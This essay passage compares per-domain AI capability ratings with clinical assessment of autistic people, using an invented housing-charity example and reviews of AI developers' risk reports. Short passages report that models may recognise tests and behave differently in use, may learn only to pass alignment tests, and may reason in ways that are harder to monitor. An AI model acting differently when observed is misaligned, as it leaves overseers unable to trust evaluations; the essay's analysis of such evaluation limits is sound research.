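Prunty and colleagues profiled six AI systems from Google and OpenAI and found that all six had similar profiles, with strong factual knowledge, language and social understanding but weak planning and reasoning about actions and objects. Scores varied much more between abilities than between systems, which suggests that a profile may be more useful for choosing which tasks to hand over than which system to buy. However, a given level may not be equally demanding for every ability, and the study didn't test people on the same questions, so it can't show that the systems are worse than people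 at planning. Prunty and colleagues say the scores can help choose tasks for a trial but can't replace it.

A complete report could be short. Suppose a housing charity wants an AI system to process applications for help with rent. A tester gives the system 400 tasks in each domain and has experienced caseworkers do the same tasks. The figures are invented:

| Domain | System's score (95% interval) | Caseworkers' score | System's weakest kind of task |
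|---|---|---|---|
| Reading typed documents | 96% (94–98) | 93% | Scanned tables, 90% |
| Calculating payments | 92% (89–95) | 87% | Backdated claims, 74% |
| Writing letters | 95% (93–97) | 91% | Refusals, 89% |
| Reading handwritten forms | 71% (67–75) | 94% | Notes in margins, 52% |
| Answering phone calls | not tested | not tested | unknown |

Above the table, the report lists the system's version, the date, the settings and the tools it could use. Below the table, it states the rule the tester wrote before running the tests. The system is suitable for unsupervised work only if, in every domain the job needs, the lower end of its interval is at least as high as the caseworkers' score. An untested domain counts as a failure. A developer's safety threshold for biology works similarly, since the result in one domain can trigger action regardless of the results in the others.

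The system averages 88.5% over the four tested domains, close to the caseworkers' average of about 91%. Under the rule, it is suitable for typed online applications, where it passes in all three domains that matter. It isn't suitable for paper applications, because of the handwriting, or for any job that includes phone calls. If the charity handles many backdated claims, it should ask the tester to rate them as a separate domain, because the system's 92% for calculating payments would otherwise hide its 74% on backdated claims.

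## Whether AI capabilities can be measured more directly than human ones

The tester in the housing charity example gave an AI system 400 tasks in each of four domains, which no clinician could do with a child. If testers can directly measure whatever a reader wants to know about an AI system, they don't need a proxy. Premise 4 (that no difference between the two cases breaks the parallel) would then be false.

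### Copies and repeats

A company can run a thousand copies of a model at once, all starting from the same state. The copies don't get tired, and they remember earlier tests only if the tester gives them a record. A tester can therefore ask the same question fifty times, change one word and see what difference the word makes, whereas a child who hears a question twice may remember it.

Clinicians have to rely on interviews, parents' reports and a short observation. Much of the behaviour they need to know about happens elsewhere, such as on a bus or in a noisy canteen. Even professionals who watch the same recorded assessment often disagree about the diagnosis.

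A rough calculation shows how much a direct test can add. Suppose the scores of a group of models have a standard deviation of 15 points on each of two benchmarks, and the benchmarks correlate at 0.73, the median that Epoch AI found. Someone who knows a model's score on the first benchmark can predict its score on the second with a typical error of

$$15 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.73^2} \approx 10 \text{ points}$$

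A direct test with 400 questions reduces the error to about 2 points. If a computer can mark the answers, the test may take only minutes. Testers can even predict fairly well how the model will do on tasks it has never tried, as ADeLe does from the demands of each task.

Long projects are harder to test because people have to judge the results. In the Remote Labor Index, three people evaluate each of 240 projects, so every system requires 720 judgements. Running more copies of the model doesn't reduce that work.

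### One model, many scores

An AI system's score depends on elicitation, which is the prompts, tools and effort that testers use to bring out the best it can do. One common technique is to let a model try a task several times and keep the best answer. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem on 30% of independent attempts, and someone can tell a right answer from a wrong one. With ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is

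$$1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 97\%$$

Both figures are correct for the same model. The 30% figure applies to a customer who makes a single request, and the 97% figure applies to a security team worried about an attacker who can keep trying.

Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its safety evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or having the model write out its reasoning before answering. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underrated its models. The company had also finished one round of tests three days late while it improved its methods for drawing out the model's capabilities. It then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

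A model that fails a test may only have needed better instructions, so a success is usually more informative than a failure. In psychological testing, an IQ test measures a person's best effort in a quiet room, while the Vineland records what the person usually does, which probably explains part of the gap between the two scores. Likewise, a benchmark result at a model's highest effort setting is a limited guide to its performance in everyday use.

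Tools affect the score too. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a system together with its built-in tools. They accept the awkward consequence that the intelligence they attribute to a model then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. A per-domain rating is therefore valid only for a particular set-up, and anyone who changes the prompts or tools may need to test the system again.

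### Errors that repetition doesn't remove

Repeating a test reduces random error. Classical test theory, which dates from the early twentieth century, treats an observed score as a true score plus random error, so the errors cancel out over many equivalent tests. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is a fairly reasonable assumption for people but not for AI systems, whose mistakes vary systematically with wording, settings and context. They write the score on question $i$ as

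$$\phi_i = \theta_i + s(x_i) + r(h) + g(c) + \epsilon_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the observed score and $\theta_i$ is the model's true ability on that question. The next three terms are the effects of the phrasing $x_i$, the settings $h$ and the context $c$, such as the developer's standing instructions. Only $\epsilon_i$ is random error.

Suppose a model would get 70% of a benchmark's questions right, averaged over all the natural ways of asking them, but the people who wrote the benchmark share a style that lowers its score by 8 points. With 10,000 questions, the tester will report about 62%, with a 95% interval of roughly 61% to 63%, which doesn't contain the true figure. Running the same questions again would give almost the same error.

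Testers can reduce this error by phrasing each question in several ways, which is much easier with a model than with a child. But ten versions of one question aren't ten independent questions, so testers have to group them when they calculate the uncertainty. Some bias will remain, because no method of rewording can cover every way people might ask.

Jo and Wilson also show that the same answers can produce different skill profiles. They tested seven openly available models on eight kinds of task and converted the results into skill ratings in two ways. The first method could attribute poor film recommendations only to weak social reasoning. The second could also attribute them to weak knowledge of the world, and it rated the models' social reasoning markedly higher. A buyer's view of the models' weaknesses would therefore depend on which skills the tester thought each task required.

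Comparisons between models were more robust. Jo and Wilson ranked the models by average score and again by a method that accounts for the difficulty of each question, and the two rankings were mostly the same.

### Leaked questions and misleading names

A model may have been trained on a benchmark's questions and memorised the answers. Burnell and colleagues note that many good benchmarks are entirely public, which makes this hard to prevent.

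Leaks can distort per-domain ratings more than an overall tier. Suppose a model can answer 60% of new questions in each of ten domains, but it has memorised half of the mathematics questions. Its mathematics score will be

$$0.5 \times 100\% + 0.5 \times 60\% = 80\%$$

The AI system's average over the ten domains rises only from 60% to 62%, but its profile now shows a 20-point strength in mathematics that it doesn't have.

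Kearns lists other problems, including mistakes in the answer keys and companies publishing only their better results. Studies have also found that changing the names in arithmetic questions can shift scores drastically, which suggests that the questions don't measure arithmetic alone.

A benchmark may not measure the ability it is named after. Kearns points out that people use a mathematics benchmark to learn whether a system can file their taxes or teach their children. The score is evidence of this only if it reflects a general mathematical ability, so the proxy problem also arises within a single domain. Kearns argues that combining many benchmarks should give a better estimate. However, combining them wouldn't remove faults that they all share.

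Models may also recognise a test and behave differently in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Cotra (2026) raises a related doubt in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Good results on tests of whether models behave as their developers intend may only mean that training taught the models to do well on those tests.

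### Looking inside a model

Researchers can record every number a model computes while it works, and no clinician has comparable access to a person's brain. But the numbers are hard to interpret. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text, and the company finds that such techniques make dishonest reasoning and unsafe behaviour easier to detect.

Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, however. This was the main long-term goal of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now focuses more on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, according to Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

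Anthropic made the change partly because models' written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Some researchers are more optimistic about the original goal. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, of the AI company Goodfire, proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons, the small units that make up a model, even in models with trillions of parameters. If this is correct, knowing what each neuron responds to is still far from knowing how often a system will misread a handwritten form. For now, testers have to give the model some forms and count the mistakes.

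### When evaluators have to ask people

Direct testing is weakest for some of the abilities that matter most for safety. When Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't replace an entry-level AI researcher, it acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Its risk report that month relied partly on a survey of staff who used its models.

METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and noted that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests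 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field.

Asking staff what a model can do is similar to asking parents what a child can do, but clinicians have a better method. They use the Vineland to ask about specific everyday activities, and they compare the answers with those for other people of the same age.

Outside evaluators can check a company's judgement only as far as the company allows. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

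METR had much wider access for another project that autumn. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of that access, which included metrics on several stages of model training, benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. METR's public report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which Anthropic redacted because it might help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions had removed important evidence, but readers can't check that evidence.

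Access to more data didn't remove the need for judgement either. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at released models could argue that, apart from one jump, the pace hadn't changed.

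Results also go out of date quickly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. It published the review on 5 November, four days before Anthropic released Fable 5.2.

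The thresholds change too. Anthropic put four versions of its safety policy into effect between 24 February and 26 May 2026. One clarified that the AI research threshold meant a doubling in the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not in researchers' productivity. A rating against the threshold therefore needs to state both the policy version and the model version. By contrast, clinicians have used the DSM-5 severity levels since 2013.

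### Support, rights and dangerous strengths

The two cases also differ in what the ratings are for. The DSM-5 levels rate how much support a person needs, which depends partly on their surroundings. Maya, the invented student, has the same abilities wherever she studies but needs less help at a college that warns her early about timetable changes than at one that doesn't, so testing her alone couldn't determine how much support she needs.

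A similar rating for an AI system would state how much supervision it needs in a particular job. The charity's system reads 71% of handwritten forms correctly, but if staff can't tell which ones it has misread, they have to check them all. Burnell and colleagues stress that tests of mental abilities can't replace trying a system on the work it will do. They also want evaluators to measure a system's tendencies, such as risk-taking, because ability alone doesn't determine how it will behave.

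A label can also affect a person's identity, how other people treat them and what help they can claim. Autistic people can object to a label, as many did to "high-functioning", and can often tell a clinician what they find difficult. Testing can tire or distress them, so a clinician can't repeat it indefinitely to get a more precise score. A misleading label for a person is therefore more serious than a misleading rating for a product. But this doesn't make the product's rating more accurate, and the product's errors can still hurt people, such as tenants whose applications it misreads.

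AI evaluators have another task that has no counterpart in planning support for autistic people. They look for dangerous strengths, and they often have to show that an ability is absent. Suppose a model fails a dangerous task in all 300 of a tester's attempts. If its true success rate were 0.5%, it would still fail 300 times in a row about 22% of the time, so the tester can't rule that rate out. Someone who made 1,000 independent attempts at the same rate would almost certainly succeed at least once:

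$$1 - 0.995^{1000} \approx 99.3\%$$

The ease of copying a model helps attackers as well as testers. It helps attackers most on tasks where they can keep trying and recognise a success, and much less where a single failure would reveal the attempt.

### What direct measurement changes

Premise 4 is false for a large amount of ordinary work. A tester can find out whether a model can calculate payments or read typed documents by trying it on a few hundred examples. Separate ratings for such work are easy to produce, so there is little excuse for inferring one ability from another.

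However, people may not use a test even if it is cheap to run. Clinicians could measure adaptive behaviour with the Vineland, yet many autistic children's records contained no adaptive score. The "high-functioning" label misled people partly because nobody had measured the relevant skills, and partly because the label was easier to find and pass on than the measurements. Better AI tests address only the lack of measurement.

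Direct measurement also weakens the case for removing the overall tier. If a tester publishes the profile beside the tier, a reader who doubts what the tier implies about coding can look up the coding score, though this helps only readers who consult the profile. A teacher who doubted what the "high-functioning" label implied about a student might have needed to wait for another assessment.

The parallel is stronger for abilities that are hard to test, such as managing a long project or automating AI research. Evaluators have to rely on surveys, related benchmarks and expert judgement, and an overall tier can look like evidence about something nobody has measured. The harm is easier to avoid if the profile shows which abilities haven't been tested. In the charity's report, the row for phone calls reads "not tested", so a manager who wants the system to answer the phone knows to arrange a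 trial first.
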